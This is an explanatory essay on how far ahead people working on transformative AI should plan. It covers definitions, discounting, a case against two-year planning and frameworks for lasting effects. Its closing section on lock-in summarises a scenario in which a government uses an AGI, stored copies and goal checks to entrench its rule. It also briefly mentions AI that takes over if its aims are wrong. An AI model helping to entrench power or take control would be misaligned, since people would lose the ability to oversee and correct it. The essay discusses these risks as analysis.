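# Long-term thinking in work on transformative technology

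## What a planning horizon is

A planning horizon is how far ahead a planner looks when weighing the effects of a choice. An engineer who sizes a storm drain looks decades ahead; a campaign manager looks as far as election day. People who work on advanced AI, or on other technologies that could remake society, have a planning horizon too, whether or not they have ever put a number on it. It bears on which problems they take up, which projects they fund and what careers they train for. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for AI models. That figure measures the length of task a model can complete and has nothing to do with planning.)

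Disagreements about how far ahead to look are often partly about what the words mean. "Transformative" can mean anything from a useful office tool to the end of paid work, and "long-term" can describe a problem, a project or a consequence.

### Transformative technology and transformative AI

Transformative technology changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, took up the term "transformative AI" when Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as those two revolutions. He wanted a definition based on impact that did not require a human-like mind. A system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

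Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, under which AI could qualify in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop the technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could drive the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons. He named other candidates besides AI, including a much deeper ability to modify the human body and brain, very cheap clean energy, and radically better manufacturing.

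Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is usually a far smaller change. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars.

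Other authors set the bar elsewhere, and some set it much lower. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. What they call plain "transformative AI" would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only their top level, "radically transformative AI", matches Karnofsky's meaning. Economists prefer a number: according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal require productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. (The measure is total-factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not account for.)

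An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. Two people with different thresholds for what counts as transformative can hold very different timelines while expecting exactly the same events. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord chooses his threshold with planners in mind. He looks for civilisational change, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Plans that come to fruition after such a point are likely to suffer serious disruption, so it is the point a planner most needs to know about.

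### Three dates that "long-term" runs together

Someone who calls an issue long-term may mean that the problem will arise far in the future, that work on it will take a long time to pay off, or that the effects will last a long time. These time spans can differ by decades.

A hypothetical standards committee meets in 2026 to specify how AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, should identify themselves to the websites they visit. The problem already exists, and the work becomes useful when software companies adopt the specification, say in 2029. If later systems then have to stay compatible with it, the same specification could still govern machine traffic in 2056. The work is plainly near-term if it is judged by when the problem arises, but it is about as long-term as technical work gets if it is judged by how long the effect lasts.

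Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate lock-in with the QWERTY keyboard, which was first patented in 1878 and which they say has been the most widely used layout for nearly 140 years. In their account, lock-in happens when a technology becomes so widely used for some purpose that changing course is extremely difficult. The term applies to good standards as well as poor ones.

They also give a stricter test, practically irreversible change. A change passes if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity passes, since removing it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people by disrupting health care and trade. By this test a change can be permanent without being large, and the keyboard is a mundane example of a lasting effect.

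Events can also settle an outcome long before most people feel its effects. Muehlhauser suggests that developments up to 1810 may have more or less guaranteed the industrial revolution's eventual impact, most of which came later. He thinks there is a decent chance that events in the next few decades will guarantee an impact of that size from AI, but he doesn't claim that the world will have felt it by then. A planner who considers only when the impact will arrive could miss the period when people can still influence it.

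How long work takes to pay off depends more on the kind of work than on the problem it addresses. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, the publisher has to bring it out, and enough people then need a year or more to read it. That holds whether the book is about a danger already present or one expected in 2050. His other examples of slow work include founding a research field, completing a PhD and rising through a large organisation or government. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds outreach to school and college students, and support for politicians in junior offices who may go on to more powerful ones. By contrast, a software engineer who patches a flaw in a system due for replacement next spring is working on a present problem and gets a result within days,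 but the patch has no effect once the system is gone.

### The near-term/long-term contrast in AI ethics

Research on the social effects of AI has had a similar confusion. Writers on the field often divided it into a near-term camp, concerned with problems such as biased algorithms and data privacy, and a long-term camp, concerned with very advanced future systems. Some in the near-term camp called the other side's worries a distraction from real problems, and some in the long-term camp replied that their problems mattered far more than any others.

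Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took this contrast apart. They compared definitions from five earlier publications and found that authors meant different things by the two terms, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is grappling with them now) and long-term issues largely by how capable the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

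- Capabilities: whether the research deals with current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it deals with immediate effects on society or with effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether the issues are fairly well understood or more speculative.
- Extremity: whether it takes in effects of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. In their analysis, only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity describe why a researcher might prefer one kind of question to another, and the two conflict because the most extreme possibilities tend to be the least well understood.

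Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to a neglected kind of question, about how today's systems might affect society over a long period. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how data-intensive applications are changing privacy norms. A scheme in which present systems have only present effects would leave out both questions. They say most of their own research is on the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities.

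They also warn that a binary hides whatever falls between its two categories. Their example is how current trends might change different sectors over the next five to ten years, which is too far off to count as immediate and much too close for anyone who takes "long-term" to mean superintelligence. They say only that the binary may have led researchers to neglect such questions, and they offer no count of projects to show that it did. They give more concrete evidence that it causes misunderstanding. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument, which was about how bad the outcome could be, had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon.

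The four-dimensional scheme for sorting research questions understandably leaves out the pay-off date, which belongs to a particular piece of work. But a planner choosing between projects needs that date, because two projects can match on all four dimensions while one delivers in six months and the other in eight years.

### A two-year cut-off and three rivals

The two-year cut-off is a rule that gives full weight to effects within two years and none to later ones. It is a simplified version of a habit that people seldom write down. Ord comes close to describing this habit when he guesses that the community working on transformative AI underrates work that needs five or more years to pay off, though he adds that nobody has a clear view of everything the community is doing. The rule applies to effects, so someone following it could still prepare for a problem that doesn't exist yet, such as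 a disaster expected in eighteen months.

One rival is a gradual discount, under which later effects count for less but never suddenly for nothing. Economists usually express this with the present-value formula:

weight = 1/(1+r)^t

Here t is the number of years until the effect, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which the weight of a future cost or benefit shrinks each year. If r is 3 per cent, a benefit of 100 units that comes in one year counts today as 100/1.03, or about 97. For each further year we divide by 1.03 again, so a benefit two years away counts as 94, one three years away as 92 and one thirty years away as 41. At this rate, the weight halves roughly every 23 years.

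No single value of r reproduces the two-year cut-off. To reduce the weight of a benefit three years away to 1 per cent, r would have to be about 364 per cent, and at that rate a benefit one year away would keep only about a fifth of its value. The formula also doesn't explain why anyone should discount. A planner might discount out of pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, or for other reasons, such as expecting people in future to be richer.

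A second alternative is a horizon of decades, which is also a cut-off but a much later one. A planner with a thirty-year horizon gives full weight to effects within thirty years and none to later effects. Adopting such a horizon requires little moral philosophy. Oxford Martin School's *How long is long term?* points out that most of today's voters have a self-interested reason to care about the middle of the century, and the youngest people alive have one to care about its end. Purely ethical reasons are needed only for the period after that, which is further away than what many people mean by the long term.

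Longtermism, a term the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2017, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its strong form makes this the dominant priority. The time spans involved are far longer than any discussed above. In one of MacAskill's formulations of the strong view, a planner should first look for the options with the best effects more than, say, a thousand years from now, and use nearer effects only to choose among those. Longtermism does not itself specify how to weight well-being at different times, but its defenders generally reject pure time preference, so they usually count a given amount of well-being the same in any century.

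| Rule | 1 year | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year cut-off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual discount at 3% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Thirty-year horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Longtermism, usual form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To see how these weights add up, suppose the identification standard does one unit of good every year from 2029 to 2056, or 28 units in total. A planner in 2026 with a two-year cut-off counts none of them. One who discounts at 3 per cent a year counts about 17.7. One with a thirty-year horizon counts all 28, as does a longtermist who weighs every year equally. Those last two disagree only if the standard, or something that follows from it, still has effects after 2056.

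A person can think long-term without being a longtermist. Someone who wants AI policy to take account of the 2050s need not hold any view about the next million years, or think that future people's claims outweigh those of people now alive. The journalist Richard Fisher, who has studied how different cultures think about the future, similarly writes in a passage that Resilience quotes that caring about tomorrow's generations "needn't mean prioritizing the future above all".

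Longtermism is concerned with how long an effect lasts, so it does not commit anyone to slow projects or problems far in the future. A longtermist who believed that an engineered pandemic could end civilisation in 2028 would have good reason to spend the next eighteen months working on that risk, and might choose the same work as a colleague who considers only the next two years.

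## The case against ignoring effects more than two years away

A two-year cut-off costs nothing when the project with the best effects over two years also has the best effects overall. The engineered pandemic expected in 2028 is a case like that. The trouble is that in work on transformative technology the two rankings often differ, and a planner who uses the cut-off then picks the worse project. The argument runs as follows:

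1. Much of what is at stake in a transformative technology falls more than two years from now.
2. Work begun now can change some of it.
3. Some of that work will fail if people leave it until the problem is close.
4. The effects in question matter.
5. Few other people are doing the work.

Therefore, a planner who gives no weight to effects after two years loses value that a planner with a longer horizon would keep.

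This conclusion is modest. It doesn't specify how far ahead to look or imply that most work should be slow, and it would hold even if only a few long projects were worth doing. But the premises are matters of degree, and one weak premise can make a project not worth doing even when the others are strong. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units to build and would prevent a harm worth 100. There is a 50 per cent chance that the harm will arise, a 40 per cent chance that the safeguard will work, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would have built it. The expected benefit is 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10, which only equals the cost. If the safeguard has an 80 per cent chance of working, the expected benefit is 20, twice the cost. If the harm is more than two years away, a planner with a two-year cut-off puts the benefit at zero in both cases, whatever the evidence about these chances.

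### A six-year problem and a two-year planner

Suppose the harm will begin at the end of year six and the safeguard takes four years to build, so someone has to start building it by the end of year two. A conscientious planner reviews her plans regularly, but she looks only two years ahead each time.

| Date of review | How far she looks | Is the harm in view? | Safeguard ready if she starts now |
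|---|---|---|---|
| Today | End of year 2 | No | End of year 4 |
| End of year 2 | End of year 4 | No | End of year 6 |
| End of year 4 | End of year 6 | Yes | End of year 8 |

Suppose a planner looks only two years ahead and needs four years to build a safeguard. If a harm is due at the end of year six, she first sees it at the end of year four. Even if she starts immediately, she finishes the safeguard two years after the damage has begun. Reviewing her plans every week wouldn't help, because she would still see the harm only two years before it struck. She would be just as late for a harm due at the end of year twenty, which she would notice at the end of year eighteen and be ready for at the end of year twenty-two. Whenever a safeguard takes longer to build than she looks ahead, she will be late by the difference. If a new problem of this kind turns up every two years, she will be two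 years late for every one, and each time she may well blame bad luck.

A strict version of the cut-off does even worse. At the end of year four the planner can see the harm, but a safeguard started then wouldn't do any good until the end of year eight. Because that is four years away, her rule gives the benefit no weight, and she has no reason to start. The same is true at the end of year six, with the damage under way, and at every later date. The strict rule excludes any project that takes more than two years to deliver anything, however near or certain the problem, and leaves only stopgaps.

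Few people apply the two-year limit strictly. Most would start a safeguard even if it was too late to finish it within two years, and would regard a half-built one as an achievement. Since a half-built safeguard is valuable mainly for what it will do once finished, these people are already counting effects more than two years away.

### What could make the premises false

Much of what is at stake can lie more than two years away even if the technology arrives soon. If transformative AI arrived in eighteen months, its effects on work, war and government would still continue for decades, and nearly all of them would fall after the two-year cut-off. Someone who expects it that soon and drops everything else to prepare is usually acting for the sake of those later effects, and so isn't ignoring them.

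If the technology arrives later, even more of the stakes lie beyond two years, and opinions about the date vary enormously. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has contrasted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with economists such as William Nordhaus. Amodei thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in only two or three years, while Nordhaus believes it might take more than a hundred. If the economists are right, less capable systems will still have decades to change institutions. A more serious objection to this premise is that the technology won't prove transformative at all, in which case much less is at stake in any year.

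It is more doubtful whether work begun now can change anything. AI may arrive early and change the world before a project is finished, or later AI systems might do the same work better. In his annual essay, *2025 letter*, Dan Wang (2025), a writer on Chinese technology who now lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, recalls a party guest telling him that nobody needs to worry about the future of manufacturing any more, "because AI will solve it for us". He heard the same about climate change at another party.

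Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that long-term research is still valuable if AI arrives before it is finished, because people can hand the unfinished work to AI researchers. His main example is the basic theory of how agents reason and make decisions, which might take humans decades to turn into anything practical. He argues that how well people can direct an AI to continue such research depends on how well they already understand it. Without a partial agenda to pass on, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. He adds that this holds even if AI is unlikely to arrive slowly.

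Readers of the post questioned how much value this preserves. One thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten, because deep theory takes time away from policy work and the safety of existing systems, and because a flawed theory could mislead later AI researchers. Another pointed out that the AI researchers have to take up the agenda, so work that AI companies' leaders don't respect might never be continued. A third answered that people outside the companies can already use models close to the best available for their own research. The factor of ten is an uncalculated guess, but the objection about competing uses of time is sound, and passing on an unfinished theory probably preserves only part of its value. Other kinds of work may be harder to pass on, since an AI system can continue a half-finished proof more easily than it can take over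 trust that two governments have built over ten years.

At least one slow effort in AI has produced results. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Ord says the field now has hundreds of practitioners and that many governments want to hire them. A decade was long enough to build something governments could use, though this doesn't show that the field has made AI safer.

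Many tasks should wait, because people who start later will know more about the problem and have better tools. A later section separates those tasks from the ones that have to start early. Waiting fails when the work needs more time than the warning allows, and extra money or talent doesn't always make up for the lost years. Much research on ageing, for instance, consists of collecting data about very slow processes. A scientist in 2040 with a far better computer still won't have twenty years of measurements of the same people unless somebody began taking them around 2020.

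Physical infrastructure can take more than two years to build. Wang writes that the United States has done a superb job building data centres but has barely increased its electricity generating capacity since 2000. China had a third of the American capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times as much in 2024. An American planner who discovers a power shortage this year will struggle to close that gap within two years.

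Ideas can also need time to develop. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord described a way one side in an arms race found to prove it had given up some of its weapons, by sawing them in half with a huge circular saw in view of the other side's spy planes. He thinks people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time.

A planner can't time her start so that the time remaining equals the time needed, because she doesn't know when the problem will arrive or how long the work will take, and she is likely to learn both too late. Ord makes a version of this point about transformative AI in a piece published by Forethought. He thinks uncertainty about its date is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when there will be time for little more than knee-jerk responses. On that view, someone who waits for the experts to agree before acting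 has in practice chosen one of the least effective options.

The easiest premise to defend is that these effects matter. Caring about the middle of the century requires no concern for people who don't yet exist. About half of the people now alive are younger than 31 or so, and a typical thirty-year-old can expect to live another four decades or more. She will be 36 when the harm in the example begins. If the safeguard is a technical standard that lasts thirty years, she will probably live under it the whole time.

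A horizon can be longer than two years without being enormous. The Long Now Foundation, established in 1996, encourages people to take responsibility for the next ten thousand years. *Against long term thinking* accepts that society is too focused on the short term, but argues that the foundation's timescale is 100 to 200 times too long. That implies a horizon of fifty to a hundred years, roughly the lifetime of people already born. Discounting at the 3 per cent rate used earlier wouldn't change much, since a harm six years away would keep about 84 per cent of its weight.

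### Evidence of two-year planning

The remaining premise is that few others are doing the work. This would be easier to accept if most people involved in advanced AI planned only a couple of years ahead. Some evidence suggests that many do, but it consists mostly of personal impressions.

Wang is bothered by how quickly conversations about AI in Silicon Valley become utopian or apocalyptic, and says this makes thinking "obsessively short term". People lose interest in problems five or ten years off because they expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to have changed everything by then. He notices the change even among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. They used to be known for thinking about the very long run, he writes, but much of the movement is now concerned with the development of AI in the next year.

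An older comment on a web forum about AI risk describes how people often answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", meaning that after somewhere between five and twenty-five years no further work would matter. Even if that were true, it would leave room for a ten-year plan. But the commenter found that most people who said this kept making "at most 2 year plans" and never learned to make longer ones. The commenter suggested learning to make fifty-year plans first, and only then shortening them because of AI. Studying things that have lasted for decades or centuries, such as science or the American constitution, might help even with a ten-year plan that thousands of people must carry out together.

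One person who replied had no ten-year or fifty-year plan apart from general savings. They said this was because long plans were hard and they hadn't got around to making one, and that it had nothing to do with AI timelines. Their explanation may be the more common one. People in most lines of work seldom plan a decade ahead, and short timelines may give some people a respectable reason for a habit they already had.

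Some people recommend ignoring effects more than two years away. Forum posts have urged readers to heavily discount any plan that relies on several years of work, and at least one forum writer has suggested that most people should expect to contribute productively for only one to three more years. In a comment on Nesov's post, David Manheim complained that people seemed "myopic". He said they treated the outcome they thought most likely as certain, and so undervalued research that would be very useful if something else happened.

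A short horizon may also have shaped the Biden administration's 2022 restrictions on semiconductor exports to China. Wang suggests that if officials believed a decisive advantage in AI was within reach, it would barely matter to them that the controls might push Chinese companies to invent alternatives, because someone would win the competition in years rather than decades. This is Wang's interpretation, and he cites no official who reasoned that way. But Ord, writing for Forethought, says that the White House did consider the danger while drafting the controls and was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives only in 2035, China will have had thirteen years to get good at making chips, and Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by then. The officials were presumably looking more than two years ahead, but if they made a mistake, it was the same kind as the planner's.

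People close to the field disagree about how its work is balanced between short and long timelines, and none of this evidence is a count of projects. Ord sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He suspects, though he isn't sure, that professionals in the field have gone beyond hedging against early AI and are betting on it. Others see the opposite problem in research on AI's social effects, a good deal of which proceeds as if there were plenty of time. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* supports Ord's view and calls for work that would help if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities across the board) came in twenty or fifty years, as well as work for the next ten.

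The premise can hold despite this uncertainty. It requires only that an extra person would achieve more on long-term work than on a crowded short-term problem, even if others are already doing long-term work. Whether this is true will vary by problem. But neglect doesn't always favor a longer horizon. Ord expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, which makes direct work on them especially valuable now. This supports fixing a present flaw this month as much as it supports starting a ten-year project.

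### The defence from quick feedback

People who plan two years ahead have a good practical defence, even if they think the future is important. Short projects show results quickly, so the people running them can find out that they are wrong.

Forecasts about AI often become outdated quickly. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher describes publishing predictions on 14 January about AI progress in 2026. About a month later, the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". If a specialist can be that far out over one year, a detailed plan for 2036 is likely to be wrong in most of its details. Ord similarly observes in his essay for Forethought that nine years before he wrote it, there were no large language models, nor any transformers, the kind of neural network on which they run.

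Quick results also make people accountable. A funder can check after eighteen months whether a team has built the tool it promised. If the team promised a safer world in 2050, its members may have retired before anyone can check, and until then they can describe almost anything as progress.

Preparing for an early crisis also leaves time to change course. Someone who prepares for a crisis in 2028 can turn to longer projects in 2029 if it doesn't come, but someone who prepares for 2040 has no second chance if the crisis comes in 2028. Defenders of short-term work add that it usually remains useful if AI takes longer, more so than long-term work does if AI comes early. They also find it easier to think concretely about a world that resembles the present one.

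The case for ignoring effects more than two years away is strong for much technical work, and for guidance that officials expect to rewrite every year. Testing a new model, patching a security flaw and building a tool to monitor AI agents all give results within months, and a team that gets one wrong can usually try again. Each step in such work prepares for the next, so a planner who takes one sensible step at a time may get about as far as one who looked ten years ahead.

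The case for ignoring later effects is weaker where a mistake is hard to undo. In the first section's example of a standard for identifying AI agents, the committee could learn in 2031 that its specification exposes users' private data. By then thousands of websites might depend on the specification, and the discovery would be of little use. Early feedback can also mislead. In the first two years of an export ban, officials would look for signs that the other country was short of chips, and would call the policy a success if they found them. The harm, a rival chip industry, might not appear for ten years.

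Being able to change course later is also worth less than it seems. A planner who decides in 2029 that she has longer than she thought can still begin to train students, build an organisation or earn the trust of a government department. But these projects consist largely of steps that must be done in order, so she will get the results about three years later than if she had begun in 2026.

The defence is strongest as advice about how often to review a plan, which is separate from how far ahead to look when making it. The planner in the example could start the four-year safeguard today and reconsider it every six months. If she spreads the cost of 10 units evenly, she will have spent 2.5 by the end of the first year. If the harm looks very unlikely by then, she can stop, having lost a quarter of the cost. If it still looks likely, she is a year closer to finishing the safeguard. Regular reviews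 give her feedback and the chance to correct course, and let a funder hold her to each stage, without requiring her to ignore the harm in year six.

A planner would still need to judge which feedback deserves a response. If she redraws her strategy with every new AI model, she may never finish anything that takes four years. Ord advises people who take longer timelines seriously to put less faith in approaches tailored to the details of today's world, and to spend less time following daily AI news.

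## How to judge problems when effects last

A planner who counts effects beyond two years still faces more problems than she can work on, so she needs a way to compare a severe problem that will soon pass with a milder one that could last for decades.

### What a longer horizon adds to the usual test

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability, a test that Karnofsky first proposed. Scale, also called importance, is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little work others are doing on it, and tractability is how easy it is to make progress.

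Multiplying the three factors gives the value of a little extra work. Suppose solving each 1 per cent of a problem is worth 50 units, and each 1 per cent increase in total effort solves another 0.2 per cent. If ten people work on the problem, an eleventh increases the effort by 10 per cent, solves about 2 per cent of it and does about 100 units of good. If a hundred people already work on it, one more does only about 10 units of good. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022) that neglect is a reason to choose a problem only when returns diminish like this. If the hundredth person achieves as much as the first, crowding is no reason to avoid a problem.

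A longer horizon mainly changes how a planner estimates a problem's scale. Over two years, she can estimate it fairly well from how many people the problem hurts and how badly. Over fifty years, she also needs to know how long the harm will last and whether it would have ended without her intervention.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* proposes three factors for judging problems with lasting effects, and his technical report with Thomas and Vallinder defines them exactly. The factors describe a state of affairs that an action brings about or prolongs, such as a law being in force.

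- Significance is the average value that the state of affairs adds per year. Formally, it is the extra value due to the action divided by the extra time due to the action, or ΔV/ΔT.
- Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts if the action goes ahead, or T.
- Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the action, or ΔT/T. It is 1 if the state of affairs would never have existed otherwise, and 0 if the action makes no difference to how long it lasts.

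When we multiply the three, the time terms cancel and leave the extra value:

(ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T) = ΔV

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. It would have existed in the middle two periods anyway, so the action adds only the first and the last. Persistence is therefore 4 periods, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Their product is 9, the same as the sum of 1 and 8.

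Something can be high on one factor and low on another. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted a very long time but has low significance, because a different layout would have changed people's lives only slightly. A scientific discovery can be important and permanent but have low contingency, because someone else would usually have made it a few years later.

Multiplying separate estimates of the three factors can mislead when the factors are related. Suppose a new rule has an even chance of being trivial, adding 1 unit of value for a single year, or important, adding 9 units a year for 99 years. Its average significance seems to be 5 units a year and its average persistence is 50 years, which gives a value of 250 if the rule is fully contingent. The true expected value is (1 + 891)/2 = 446, because the rule lasts longest when it matters most. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining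 significance under uncertainty as the expected extra value divided by the expected extra time.

### A large, brief problem and a small, lasting one

Suppose a planner has time to solve only one of two problems, which would take equal effort to solve. In Problem A, a welfare agency uses a faulty program that wrongly stops people's benefits. This does 100 units of harm a year, and the agency will correct it after two years. Problem B is a gap in the law that leaves people with no practical way to challenge a computer's decision. It would do 10 units of harm a year for 50 years, but there is a one-half chance that legislators would correct it at once anyway.

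| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 100 units a year | 10 units a year |
| Persistence | 2 years | 50 years |
| Contingency | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of solving it, counting two years | 200 | 10 |
| Value of solving it, counting the full span | 200 | 250 |

Inside two years A wins by far. Over the full span B wins, 250 to 200.

B's lead is fragile, though. Its expected cost is only 5 units a year, so it takes 40 years to match A's. A planner with a thirty-year horizon would still choose A, by 200 to 150. A would also be the better choice if the chance that legislators would act anyway were above 60 per cent, or if B cost over 25 per cent more to solve. The case for B would also weaken if legislators had a little over a 4 per cent chance of closing the gap each year, instead of a one-half chance at the start. B's expected cost would then fall to about 200, level with A's.

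Discounting can also reverse the result. If each year's cost falls at the end of the year, A is worth 197 and B 196 at a discount rate of 1 per cent, so A moves back ahead at about that rate. At 3 per cent, A leads by 191 to 129. A planner who wants to work on B therefore needs a view about discounting, which later sections discuss.

Both problems hurt people today, so the planner is choosing between a brief harm and a lasting one rather than between a present harm and a distant one.

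### Value as the area under a curve

Ord applies similar reasoning to the whole of humanity's future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025). He graphs the value of humanity at each moment against time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its length. The value of an action is the area between the curves with and without it. On such a graph, Problem A lowers the curve by 100 units for two years, and Problem B lowers it by 10 units for fifty years.

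The height of the curve can stand for happiness, or for a wider list of goods that includes knowledge and art. Ord requires only that value be something we can add up and assign to particular times. He accepts that this leaves out any part of morality that has nothing to do with value, such as absolute rules.

He compares four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount of time, which moves the whole curve to the left. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain adds the same amount of value at every later moment, and an enhancement raises value at every later moment by the same percentage.

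To see how these differ, suppose value rises linearly from 10 units a year to 30 units a year, when the future ends, so the average is 20. The table shows the results of Ord's formulas for futures of 50 and 100 years with the same starting and final values.

| Change | Formula for the value added | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (final value − present value) × years advanced | 20 | 20 |
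| Speed-up of 1% | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/1.01) × length | 5 | 10 |
| Gain of 1 unit a year | size of gain × length | 50 | 100 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01 × average value × length | 10 | 20 |

Doubling the length of the future doubles the value of everything except the advancement. An advancement in effect replaces one year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, and it does so only once, however long the future is.

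These figures assume that the end comes on a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out. If people cause the end themselves, for instance with a dangerous technology, faster progress may also bring it forward. The one-year advancement then loses a year at today's level and gains nothing, so its value falls from plus 20 to about minus 10. The value of the speed-up in the 50-year case falls from plus 5 to minus 10. Ord concludes that speeding up all kinds of progress at once is not reliably good. People might do better to advance some things, such as defensive technologies, ahead of others.

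Ord also compares these changes with reducing existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential for good. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, the same effect as a 1.25 per cent enhancement. That is worth 12.5 units in the 50-year example, which is less than the one-year advancement, and 25 units in the 100-year example, which is more. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, Ord thinks a one-year advancement would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and the improvement looks far easier to achieve. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much of the future a planner counts.

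Ord himself raises the serious difficulty that many apparently permanent improvements would have happened anyway. The agricultural revolution arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner. By contrast, the phonetic alphabet appeared only once. He thinks changes are most likely to be contingent if they save something irreplaceable or come before a lock-in.

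His framework also covers temporary effects, which a planner can model as fading over time or as lasting at full strength for a set period and then ending. The graph can therefore be used for a standard that lasts forty years as well as for the fate of humanity.

### How strong is the evidence for lock-in in AI?

Writers on advanced AI often use "lock-in" to mean something stronger than the persistence of a keyboard layout. One definition in the collection *What is lock in* requires a very high probability that some property of the world will hold for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its final state falls sharply. The feature can still change after that, but within a much narrower range. MacAskill adds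 that there is no clear boundary between lock-in and other cases in which early events shape later ones. A planner can therefore ask how many years a state of affairs is likely to last without deciding whether it counts as locked in.

Concentration of power carries the largest stakes. MacAskill describes how a government that already dominated the world could make its constitution last indefinitely. It would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police robot obey. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. A government might not need all of this at the start. If it could secure its rule for 10 years, it could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".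 *How to make the future better* describes another route, in which a country uses a temporary lead in technology to claim resources elsewhere in the solar system. These might supply a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth, so the country could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

There is good evidence that rulers would try to make their values last. MacAskill cites Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. His case that a modern ruler could succeed for centuries depends on future AI removing two limits on past rulers, who died and couldn't choose their successors' values. He says he isn't confident that such events will happen, but he expects the spread of possible values for the future, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century,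 mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill confuses a takeover by an immortal power that forbids any change with competition among many groups that gradually makes the fittest values the most common. The difference matters because early choices could decide who takes over, but competition might produce much the same values whatever anyone chose in the 2020s. A planner concerned with the next thirty years can set most of this dispute aside, since ten years of entrenched rule would already be a disaster on that timescale.

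We have more experience with legal precedent, and less is at stake in most individual cases. For example, courts and legislatures have to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Later judges may follow an early answer, and companies may build products and insurance around it. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have shaped the very long term, because the liberal values in their constitution have survived in recognisable form for more than 250 years. But people tend to remember the constitutions that lasted, so this example is little evidence of how long a typical law's influence lasts.

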